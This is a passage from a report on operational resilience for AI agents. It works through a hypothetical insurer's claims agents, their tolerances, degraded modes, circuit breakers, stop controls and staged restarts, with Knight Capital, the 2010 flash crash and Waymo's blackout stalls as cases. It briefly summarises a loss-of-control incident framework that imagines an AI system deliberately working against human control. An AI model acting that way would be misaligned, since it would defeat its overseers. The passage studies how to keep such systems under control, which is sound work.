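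The time limit largely determines the size of the backup. Suppose the agents are unavailable for all five days of the storm, the insurer has no second supplier, and 3,000 emergencies arrive over those days. With a 48-hour limit, the handlers have seven days from the start of the storm to decide all of them, or about 429 a day. The table assumes that they take the oldest emergencies first and leave everything else.

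| Limit for emergency claims | Decisions needed a day | Handlers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 500 | 50 |
| 48 hours | 429 | 43 |
| 5 days | 300 | 30 |
| 7 days | 250 | 25 |

The insurer has 25 handlers, so it needs 18 more, or another way of deciding claims, to meet the 48-hour limit. A second model reserved for emergencies would reduce the work to about 238 referrals a day if it needed a third more review than the first. The existing handlers could manage that, but they could do only 12 checks a day and would need more than 12 days to complete 149. The insurer would meet its time limit but have very little idea whether it was meeting its limit on errors. Six more handlers would restore the 70 daily checks.

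A tighter limit on errors requires more checking. Showing that fewer than 1% of payments are wrong takes 299 checks that find no errors, about twice as many as for 2%. For some services, narrowing what the agents can decide alone may take less work than checking everything they decide.

### Limits that firms already meet

With a seven-day limit, the insurer would need no new staff and could truthfully report that it was within its tolerance. This is the main objection to letting firms choose their own limits. *How are firms meeting the March 2025 deadline*, by Forvis Mazars, a consultancy that advises such firms, describes some of them setting their tolerances in line with their existing recovery time objectives. That reverses the method, because the limit then depends on what the systems can do rather than on what customers can bear.

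The early tolerances gave some support to the suspicion. In *What will operational resilience look like going forward*, a speech on the PRA's supervision, Mackinnon (2022) reported that some firms' limits for CHAPS payments, Britain's large same-day bank transfers, ranged from two days to two weeks. Bank size may explain some of this range, because the limits concerned the firms' own safety and soundness, and a large bank may survive a disruption that would cause a small one to fail. Still, a sevenfold range for the same service needs explaining, and Mackinnon expected "challenging conversations" with the firms. The FCA also found that tolerances varied widely and that firms gave limited reasoning about when harm became intolerable.

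Supervisors mostly respond by demanding that firms explain their limits. The FCA's rulebook chapter, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, requires a firm to justify each limit in writing and have its board approve the record. If the FCA finds the result inadequate and the firm will not change it, the FCA can use its statutory powers to require specific steps. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) reports that, in its 2026 review, the FCA challenged firms that claimed they could recover from any scenario, and asked whether their boards had enough evidence to approve that claim. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* adds that the FCA praised firms that used harm thresholds and measures other than time.

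These reviews can expose a badly argued limit, but for most services the firm still chooses the limit and has an incentive to choose a loose one. The FCA expects firms to report every failure to meet a tolerance, so an insurer with a 48-hour limit may have to report disruption from a storm that a competitor with a seven-day limit need not report. A board can guard against this by fixing the limit before it sees the staffing figures. If the insurer justifies seven days in writing by citing its 25 handlers and never mentions customers living in a wet house, it has based the limit on its capacity rather than on what customers can tolerate.

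### What the law requires

The four sets of legal rules below require firms to limit different things, and only one was written specifically for AI.

| Rules | Start | What they ask for | How they reach AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | March 2022, in full since March 2025 | The longest tolerable disruption to each important service, with other measures where appropriate | As a resource behind a service |
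| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | January 2025 | Continuity plans and recovery targets for technology | As information and communication technology |
| Australia's CPS 230 | July 2025 | The longest disruption, the greatest data loss and a minimum service level | Through general duties on operations and suppliers |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems | By name |

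Under the UK rules, a firm must be able to stay within its tolerances in a severe but plausible scenario, and it must test this regularly. The firm stays responsible even when a supplier causes the breach, so the insurer cannot blame the company that hosts its model. A British insurer also answers to two regulators with different concerns. The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities for clients. Disruption harms the clients after six hours and threatens the firm after eight. The firm may work to the six-hour limit if it can show that it has considered both risks.

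Neither regulator requires a firm to keep a service running regardless of the harm. The FCA says a firm should generally not stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. A firm may restore a reduced service when the benefits outweigh those of waiting for a full repair. The insurer's 48-hour limit therefore does not justify letting faulty agents pay claims.

DORA approaches continuity through technology. Article 12 requires financial firms to set, for each function, recovery times that meet agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios, and Article 28 requires exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions. Shelby reads the law, including its duties on testing and suppliers, as covering any AI system that supports a financial service. An insurer that met its DORA recovery targets would still need to work out when a delay harms a customer.

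CPS 230, a standard from Australia's prudential regulator, is closer to the insurer's own tolerance. It classifies claims processing as a critical operation for insurers and requires a minimum service level while the insurer is using alternative arrangements. It does not require a separate limit on wrong decisions, so an Australian insurer would have to add the 2% itself.

Article 15 of the AI Act addresses wrong outputs from high-risk systems. A system must perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state its accuracy. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which its maker may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. But these requirements apply to the system, and the article doesn't limit how long a customer may go without the service.

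The EU has also postponed these rules. According to Shelby, a provisional political agreement of 7 May 2026 moved the dates to December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so a home insurer's claims agents would probably fall outside it even then.

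On 15 May 2026, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They warned that these models already exceed a skilled practitioner's abilities in cyber attacks, at greater speed and lower cost. They told firms to find and fix weaknesses faster, watch their suppliers and be ready to recover quickly. They said the statement set no new expectations, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply the existing ones. The statement mainly covers attackers' use of AI and offers little help to an insurer whose own agents are making mistakes.

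The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which the authorities work with the industry, followed with guidance in June. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) describes it as a consolidation of existing commentary from industry and public bodies. The group's most concrete point is that firms may have to fix weaknesses in days where they used to take weeks, as A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports. Faster fixes mean more changes to live systems, and any of them could stop the claims service or alter its answers. The PRA already expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often, so the insurer should run its canary set after every urgent fix as well as every hour.

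## Decide when the system carries on, does less or stops

Under its tolerance, the insurer must handle emergencies within 48 hours and get no more than 2% of payments wrong. It could not stay within both limits in a storm if it could only switch the agents on or off, so it plans degraded modes, in which the agents run with fewer functions, at lower speed or with narrower powers.

### Five possible responses

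When a shock takes a system outside the conditions its designers planned for, or cuts it off from the people who supervise it, the system can carry on, carry on with narrower powers, hold and wait, move to a safe state, or hand the work over. The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can undo a wrong action, how much harm a delay causes, and whether a safe state exists.

Carrying on is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, or when stopping would do immediate damage. The claims agents can keep sorting new claims through almost any disruption, because a handler can move a misfiled claim to the right queue. Software that balances the load on an electricity grid has to carry on because it acts within milliseconds, too fast for a person to take over, and a pause could let one failure cause others.

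Narrowing the system's powers helps when only part of its judgement has become unreliable. For example, agents that misprice rewiring behind wet walls can still tell whether a policy covers storm damage. Holding a decision works when delay does little harm and better information is coming, as when a customer with a stained ceiling waits for a surveyor. The hold needs a time limit in case the damage spreads.

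A safe state is the right choice when a wrong action could do lasting damage and the system can stop without causing more. For the agents, the safe state is to send no money, which protects the insurer's accounts but doesn't help a family without a roof. Handing the work to a person can help the family if someone has time to take it.

A rough calculation helps in choosing between acting now and waiting for a person. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the average unrecoverable loss from a wrong action, and D the harm of the delay plus the value of the person's time. The agents should act when p × L, the expected loss from acting now, is less than D.

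| Payment | Loss if wrong (L) | Cost of waiting (D) | Error rate above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settlement of £3,000 | £600 | £20 | 3.3% |
| Emergency advance of £500 | £500 | £200 | 40% |

If 2% of payments are wrong, the agents should both settle ordinary claims and pay advances. If the storm pushes the error rate to 10%, they should stop settling ordinary claims but keep paying advances. These figures are invented, and a night in a cold house is hard to price, but a 10% error rate would justify stopping the advances only if waiting cost less than £50.

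An advance is also easier to correct than a settlement. It is a part payment, so the insurer can usually make up for a mistake by paying less later, and the most it can lose is £500. The pricing error doesn't affect the advance, because the amount doesn't depend on what the rewiring costs. The board has to agree before the storm that an advance counts as the decision the insurer promises within 48 hours. It arguably does, since the money gets the roof covered, but an insurer that decided this during the storm would be loosening its own limit.

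Government advice on AI agents also favours actions that people can undo. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries published joint guidance, announced by one of them, the American agency CISA (2026). In a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the agencies tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

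### Modes for the claims agents

The insurer writes its choices into a table that staff can apply without a meeting.

| Mode | What the agents may do | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Settle or refer every claim | No trigger below applies |
| Emergencies first | The same, but handlers take only emergency referrals and checks | More than 250 referrals in 24 hours |
| Advances only | Pay £500 advances on emergencies; assess other claims without paying | Four or more wrong payments in 70 checks, two hourly canary scores in a row below the normal range, or ten minutes without contact with the control server |
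| Hold | Accept and sort claims, but pay nothing | More than 100 payments in ten minutes, or one payment above the agents' limit |
| Stopped | Nothing; a second model or the handlers take the emergencies | No answer from the hosted model for 15 minutes, or any payment during a hold |

The triggers work at different speeds because some harms build up faster than others. The 70 checks take handlers a day, which is fast enough to catch a gradual loss of accuracy. A software loop that pays the same claim repeatedly needs a trigger that acts within minutes. On a storm day the agents make about 29 payments every ten minutes, so a limit of 100 is well above normal variation. If the average payment is £3,000, the loop could pay out about £300,000 before the hold begins.

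Some triggers depend on work that the storm may interrupt. If overloaded handlers skip the checks, the error alarm cannot go off, so the insurer also limits the agents to paying advances after any day with fewer than 70 checks. The second model can take over if the hosted model fails, but it runs on the same agent software. If that software keeps making payments during a hold, only the handlers can take over.

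Restoring the agents' wider powers should take more evidence than narrowing them did. If four errors in 70 checks narrowed their powers and three in 70 restored them, the agents could switch back and forth every day. After an accuracy alarm, the insurer could require 149 checks without an error, which would confirm that the error rate is within its 2% limit. For these checks, handlers compare their own answers with assessments that the agents make without paying claims.

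Even agents whose true error rate is 1%, half the limit, would pass this test on the first attempt only 22% of the time. The insurer can accept the resulting delay, because ordinary claims can wait, or it can restore the agents' powers over small claims first.

### How closely people supervise each task

The modes set what the agents may do, but the insurer must also decide how much a person takes part in each action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets out four kinds of human oversight for critical infrastructure, such as energy, transport and water. The paper mainly covers robots and vehicles, but the categories fit office work too.

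| Oversight | The person's part | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation; designers set the safety limits | Balancing an electricity grid in milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watches, and can override | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| In the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Restoring a service after a failure |
| In command | Sets goals, limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

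The practical difference between the two arrangements is that a system with someone on the loop goes ahead if that person does nothing, while a system with someone in the loop waits.

Sharma and Pursiainen match oversight to factors including the complexity of the task, the consequences of an error, the time available and the strain on the person. An organisation can use several kinds of oversight at once and switch between them. For transport, they suggest on-the-loop supervision in routine running and approval or command in emergencies. In hospitals, where an error can be fatal, approval is the default.

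If a handler at the insurer had to approve each of the 600 emergency payments on a storm day, 350 households would still be waiting that evening. Putting managers in command works better in a storm. They set the size of the advance, how many advances the agents may pay and the triggers, and the agents act within those limits while handlers take the referrals.

Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that people's judgement also suffers in a crisis, when stress and too much information narrow their attention. They recommend exercises and simulation training, and accept greater autonomy only where people can monitor a system, interrupt it and take control in time. Their proposal draws on law, technical standards and crisis research, but they don't report testing it.

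### Circuit breakers and escalation

Interrupting a system in time may require acting without waiting for a person. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes circuit breakers from escalating measures. A circuit breaker acts automatically at a preset threshold, and operators can reset it quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way after steep falls, and nuclear plants shut down reactors when readings leave the safe range. Escalating measures are deliberate steps of increasing severity. More senior people authorise each step, and it stays in force until someone has verified that the danger is over.

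Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, and escalation when an AI system is deliberately working against human control. The framework's measures range from kill switches, rate limits and compulsory human checks at a single facility to the emergency shutdown of power supplies in a catastrophe. Most of the insurer's triggers are circuit breakers at the facility level.

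It can be hard to tell an accident from hostile action while it is happening. If payments start going to strange accounts, the insurer may not know for hours whether a software fault or an intruder is responsible. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and concedes that the distinction between the two responses needs more work. The insurer can let the breaker trip automatically and reset it only after someone has found the cause, so it doesn't have to decide at once which it is facing.

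Gruetzemacher also proposes that the threshold for triggering a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. Moving the agents to advances delays ordinary claims, but the tolerance allows this, so the insurer can accept an occasional false alarm from the 70 checks. A full stop in a storm leaves hundreds of emergencies unanswered, so it needs stronger evidence. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns because a false alarm would do too much harm.

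### Who can order a stop

Knight Capital, an American broker, had no breaker to halt the system that sent its orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how that system failed on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code on that server sent out millions of orders in response to 212 from customers. In 45 minutes, Knight built up positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million.

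Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Staff had to notice the breach themselves, using a monitoring tool that did not display the limits. They had no guidance on when to disconnect the system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse.

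The insurer can avoid this by letting any handler or engineer order a hold, and requiring two named managers to agree before payments resume. A mistaken one-hour hold on a storm day delays about 175 payments, whereas a mistaken restart can send out as many wrong payments in an hour, and someone has to recover the money. A full stop needs the duty manager's approval because it prevents the agents from handling emergencies. If the duty manager doesn't answer within ten minutes, the engineer on shift may order the stop.

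Staff should be able to stop one function without stopping the rest. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for firms that run agents, describes automatic cutoffs and fallbacks for every external service an agent uses. AWS also recommends monitoring and cutoffs for each tool. The insurer could have separate switches for pricing, paying claims, refusing claims and writing to customers, and each switch could apply only to a certain region, type of damage or amount. If the pricing tool fails, staff can switch it off and keep paying advances, which don't need it.

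Refusals need their own switch because a limit on payments cannot catch an agent that wrongly rejects claims. Such an agent sends out no money, so it looks safe on every measure of spending. In a storm, the insurer could let agents approve claims but send every refusal to a handler, though this would mean more referrals.

### Stopping without the network

The dependency map showed that a login failure could lock engineers out of the control that stops the agents. Any stop command sent over a network has a similar weakness, because the agents keep making payments if the command does not arrive.

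The insurer can instead let the agents settle claims only while they hold a credential that the control server renews every ten minutes. If the server fails or the link breaks, the credential expires without anyone having to send a command. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to work the same way, so that a breaker that fails leaves the system disconnected.

This default is a problem where people depend on the service. A broken control server would stop every payment, including those for emergencies. The insurer therefore has a separate permission for advances, which lasts 24 hours without contact and covers up to 420 payments. That is the number of emergencies the agents handle without a referral on a storm day. At £500 each, the agents could pay out at most £210,000, and the board can decide before a crisis whether to risk that amount.

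Something besides the agents' own software should also enforce the cap, since a fault in that software could remove it. The insurer could arrange for its bank to refuse any payment after the 420th, and to block the account after a phone call from a named manager. Both would work while the insurer's own systems were down. The manager needs the procedure and the phone number on paper. AWS warns that some firms keep emergency procedures in systems that depend on the same infrastructure as the failed agents, and that some contact lists are full of people who have changed jobs.

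### Half-finished claims

On a storm day, 250 claims arrive every hour. If the agents take 20 minutes over each, about 83 are in progress at any moment, and a stop interrupts them all. Most of these interruptions cause no trouble, because an agent that has only read the photographs can start again. But if an agent is stopped after ordering a payment and before recording that the bank has made it, it may restart from the last record and pay the same customer twice.

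If this step takes a minute, a stop interrupts about three payments. The agents record each payment under a unique reference before ordering it, so after a stop a handler can look up three references instead of reviewing 83 claims. The bank rejects a second payment with the same reference.

Other actions continue after the software stops. A roofer the agents have booked will still turn up, and a family may already be on its way to a hotel. The insurer has to decide beforehand, for each kind of action, whether a stop cancels it, lets it finish or passes it to a handler. It would normally honour the hotel booking and let a handler confirm the roofer.

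Knight kept losing money after the orders stopped. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own, and it still had to unwind those positions at whatever price the market offered.

### Restarting in stages

Suppose the link to the control server fails for four hours on a storm day. Under their longer permission, the agents pay 70 advances worth £35,000 in that time. Nobody supervised these payments, so the insurer reviews them before it restores the agents' other powers.

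Staff first list what the agents did. They compare the agents' log with the bank's record and the claims database, because a fault that made the agents pay wrongly could also have damaged the log. If the bank's record has 70 payments and the log has only 68, a handler investigates the two that weren't logged.

Next, staff remove duplicates. Customers who heard nothing may have claimed again by phone, and each new claim has its own number, so staff match claims by policy, address and date of damage. Matching claims can still be for separate damage, such as a roof lost in the morning and heating lost in the afternoon, so a handler decides the doubtful cases.

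The handlers then correct the errors, starting with households that should have received money but did not. Overpayments can wait because the insurer can deduct the excess from the final settlement. With 70 advances to review, the handlers can check every one if they skip that day's usual sample.

The insurer also has to confirm that the agents are working from live data. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million. An insurer could make a similar mistake by restoring last month's repair prices or a list of policies that omits new customers.

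The last step is to reopen. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For the insurer, that means the agents can assess claims but not pay them.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess claims without paying | Data confirmed as live, and three canary scores in the normal range |
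| 2 | Pay emergency advances | Every payment made during the outage accounted for |
| 3 | Settle ordinary claims under £1,000 | Fewer than four wrong in a day's 70 checks |
| 4 | Settle all claims | |

Handlers take the emergencies during the first stage. The agents must also release the waiting claims gradually. One storm day's 5,400 ordinary claims would produce 1,620 referrals, which is more than six days' work for the handlers. If the referrals all arrived at once, any new emergency would get lost among them.

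### When many firms stop at once

A hold that makes sense for one firm can do harm if its competitors hold at the same time. This happened in US financial markets on 6 May 2010, when the main share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), reconstructs the event, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its executive summary.

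The trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Traders were already nervous, but the company used an algorithm that aimed to keep selling 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them on, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of methods that took account of price and time.

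At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m.

Individual shares had no such pause, and many were still falling. The firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their systems when prices moved too far. Each pause gave staff time to find out whether the data was wrong, how much the firm could lose and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some firms then offered to buy and sell fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could cover only some of the shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

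With so few buyers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. By about 3 p.m. firms had checked their systems and resumed trading, and most prices were back to normal. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

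The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that one firm's withdrawal may hardly affect a market, but that a crisis can develop if many firms withdraw together. When one firm's system pauses, the remaining firms face more orders and more volatile prices, which can trigger their pauses too. If the exchange pauses trading, every firm stops at once, so none has to keep trading after others have withdrawn.

One event is not enough to show that the five-second pause caused the recovery. The futures price might have turned anyway, and shares recovered later without a market-wide halt. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures market's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded the same way on the three previous days.

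Regulators extended the idea of a shared pause. Under rules the SEC approved in June 2010, trading in a share stopped on all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The SEC's staff also planned to consider limits that would block trades outside a price range but let trading continue within it. This resembles narrowing a system's powers instead of stopping it.

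A pause that is safe for one autonomous system can cause harm when many systems pause at once. Waiting at a dark traffic light is cautious for a single robotaxi, but a fleet that waits can block a city's junctions. Similarly, a storm affects all the home insurers in a region at once, and if they all rely on similar models, unfamiliar damage could lead their agents to pause payments at the same time. Roofers would then go unpaid by every insurer and might stop taking emergency jobs. An insurer can reduce this risk a little by continuing to pay advances, but no single firm can see the triggers the others have set for a pause, so a regulator or trade body would have to collect them.

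### Whether anyone can afford the stop

A stop control is credible only if people can manage without what it shuts down. Gruetzemacher argues this for national emergencies, where containing an AI system might require shutting down networks or power supplies. Leaders who expect a shutdown to cut off food, medicine and electricity will hesitate to order it, even when they should. Gruetzemacher therefore counts secure food supplies, medicine supply chains and spare power capacity as preparations for stopping an AI system. No government has tested the argument at national scale.

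The duty manager at the insurer faces the same decision on a smaller scale. The insurer has 25 handlers and no second model, so each day of a full stop during the storm leaves another 350 emergencies unanswered, or 1,050 after three days. Knowing this, the manager will want more proof that the agents are failing before stopping them, and the agents will keep making wrong payments in the meantime. An automatic trigger removes the manager's hesitation, but whoever sets its threshold knows the same numbers and may set it too high.

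AWS advises firms to keep plans, fallback systems and staff for critical work while agents are offline. Meeting the 48-hour limit during a five-day stoppage takes 43 handlers. With that many, the manager could stop the agents on the first day of the storm and still meet the deadline for every emergency.

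## Provide enough people to answer the system's requests for help

The insurer would need 43 handlers to get through a storm with its agents switched off. It also needs handlers while the agents are running, because the agents refer many more cases to them during a shock. Waymo had this problem during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025.

### The blackout

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. The employee advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, and the car then normally proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo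 introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published the week of the blackout.

In January 2026, Waymo gave its fullest account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. San Francisco's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

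| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights go dark; Waymo sees no notable problems in the first hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
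| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to clear a car from a street near a fire; ten minutes later they are still on hold | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of robotaxi incidents reach their peak | SFMTA |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power. It counted 829 cars that had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It said its remote staff's response times were "longer than typical" but gave no figures.

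Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout. Even if all 70 had been on duty and had served only San Francisco, each could have been responsible for up to 12 cars. Waymo declined to say at the hearing how many remote operators it has per car in its fleet, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported.

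The city's dispatchers had trouble getting through too. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city was also receiving about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's management directly. Sam Cooper, an incident response manager at Waymo, admitted at the hearing that the company "did not perform well" on communication, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

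SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its staff recorded only some of the incidents because they were busy running the service. It also acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the stalled cars' effects from the blackout's.

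### Counting stoppages and vehicles

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

Some reports have confused the number of these stoppages with the number of cars. The County Transportation Authority's summary of the hearing, for example, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalling. Only 829 cars were in the area, so at least 764 of the stoppages involved a car that had already stopped once. Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) undercounts the stranded cars at just over 60, which is roughly how many stoppages ended with someone retrieving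 the car by hand. Waymo says that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 retrievals, including some of cars parked out of traffic. City officials also put the number of retrievals at more than 60, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

Some of the 1,593 stoppages happened in ordinary traffic or behind other stationary vehicles, not at dark signals. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage had been at one of them, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a two-minute wait. But one stationary car can block a junction for everyone behind it, so a fleet that handles most junctions well can still obstruct a city's traffic.

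### Could Waymo have stopped sooner?

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and blamed the blackout's size for the surge in requests for help. Koopman, a safety specialist, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in Smart Cities Dive and has described the stoppages as a failure of operational management. He told Fortune that the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

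Both sides agree that requests exceeded the capacity to answer them. They differ mainly on whether Waymo should have expected this and how quickly it should have reacted. The city's records support Koopman's view that Waymo should have expected it. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The mayor had to step in that time too. The June problem involved the hotline rather than the cars' requests, but it was a warning that Waymo had too few people to answer calls in an emergency.

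By Waymo's own account, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. The city recorded the first obstruction more than two and a half hours before the surge. Cooper told the hearing that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The company also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

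An earlier suspension would probably have helped, though it would not have cleared the streets at once. The city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, when the remaining cars still had to park or drive back to depots. Recalling a fleet takes time, so a company has to start before its staff are overwhelmed if it wants the cars off the road by then.

### What has changed since

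Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, one of its product directors, told the hearing that the company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to ask remote staff about dark lights. Waymo has given its hotline staff more training, set up a system for prioritizing problems, and promised to keep a line open to the city during large emergencies.

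The blackout setting gives every car in the region the answer to one question in advance. It works only if someone marks the right area in time, and it does not cover other kinds of disaster. After an earthquake, cars might need to know whether a bridge was safe or whether they could drive around rubble. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that a company could handle an earthquake.

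California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars can use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Under these rules, summarised in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report when cars become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet for public safety. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

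A dispatcher who waited 53 minutes in December should therefore now get an answer in 30 seconds. The DMV's summary mentions licensing and training standards for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff and no time limit for answering the cars' requests for help. A company could answer every fire department call promptly while its cars waited at junctions for remote assistants.

The CPUC was meanwhile considering Waymo's application to expand. On 1 May 2026 its staff asked how the company would protect passengers during major disruptions, and on 15 May Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The staff approved the expansion on 14 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026) reported that the approval covers 18 counties and will allow Waymo to more than triple its service area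 around Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The approval provides little evidence about whether Waymo could now handle a similar blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff could check only whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the December blackout. The staff rejected this as a ground for protest because the DMV is responsible for road safety and the commission decides wider policy in a separate proceeding.

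In that proceeding, SFMTA had asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises with city agencies to test them. Commissioner Baker's proposal of 4 September, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers other topics, such as airports and permit reinstatement. A state bill, SB 1246, would set emergency response standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend stalled cars. It was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly on 19 August, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). The DMV has since barred Waymo from California's freeways, but Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) attributes the ban to cars entering construction zones.

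### Why requests arrive together

Managers usually staff a help desk for the average number of requests, plus a margin for busy days. The margin can be small if the requests are independent, because a rise in one place will usually coincide with a fall in another.

The insurer's agents refer 200 claims on an average day. If those referrals were independent, the daily number would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting unrelated events. It would typically differ from the average by about 14, the square root of 200, and would exceed 250 about once in ten years, so 25 handlers would be plenty.

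The same assumption lets a growing company keep less spare capacity relative to its workload. At 800 referrals a day, the typical variation is only 28, so 100 spare places give about the same protection as 50 did at 200 referrals. Spare capacity has fallen from a quarter of the workload to an eighth, but nobody notices the difference on ordinary days.

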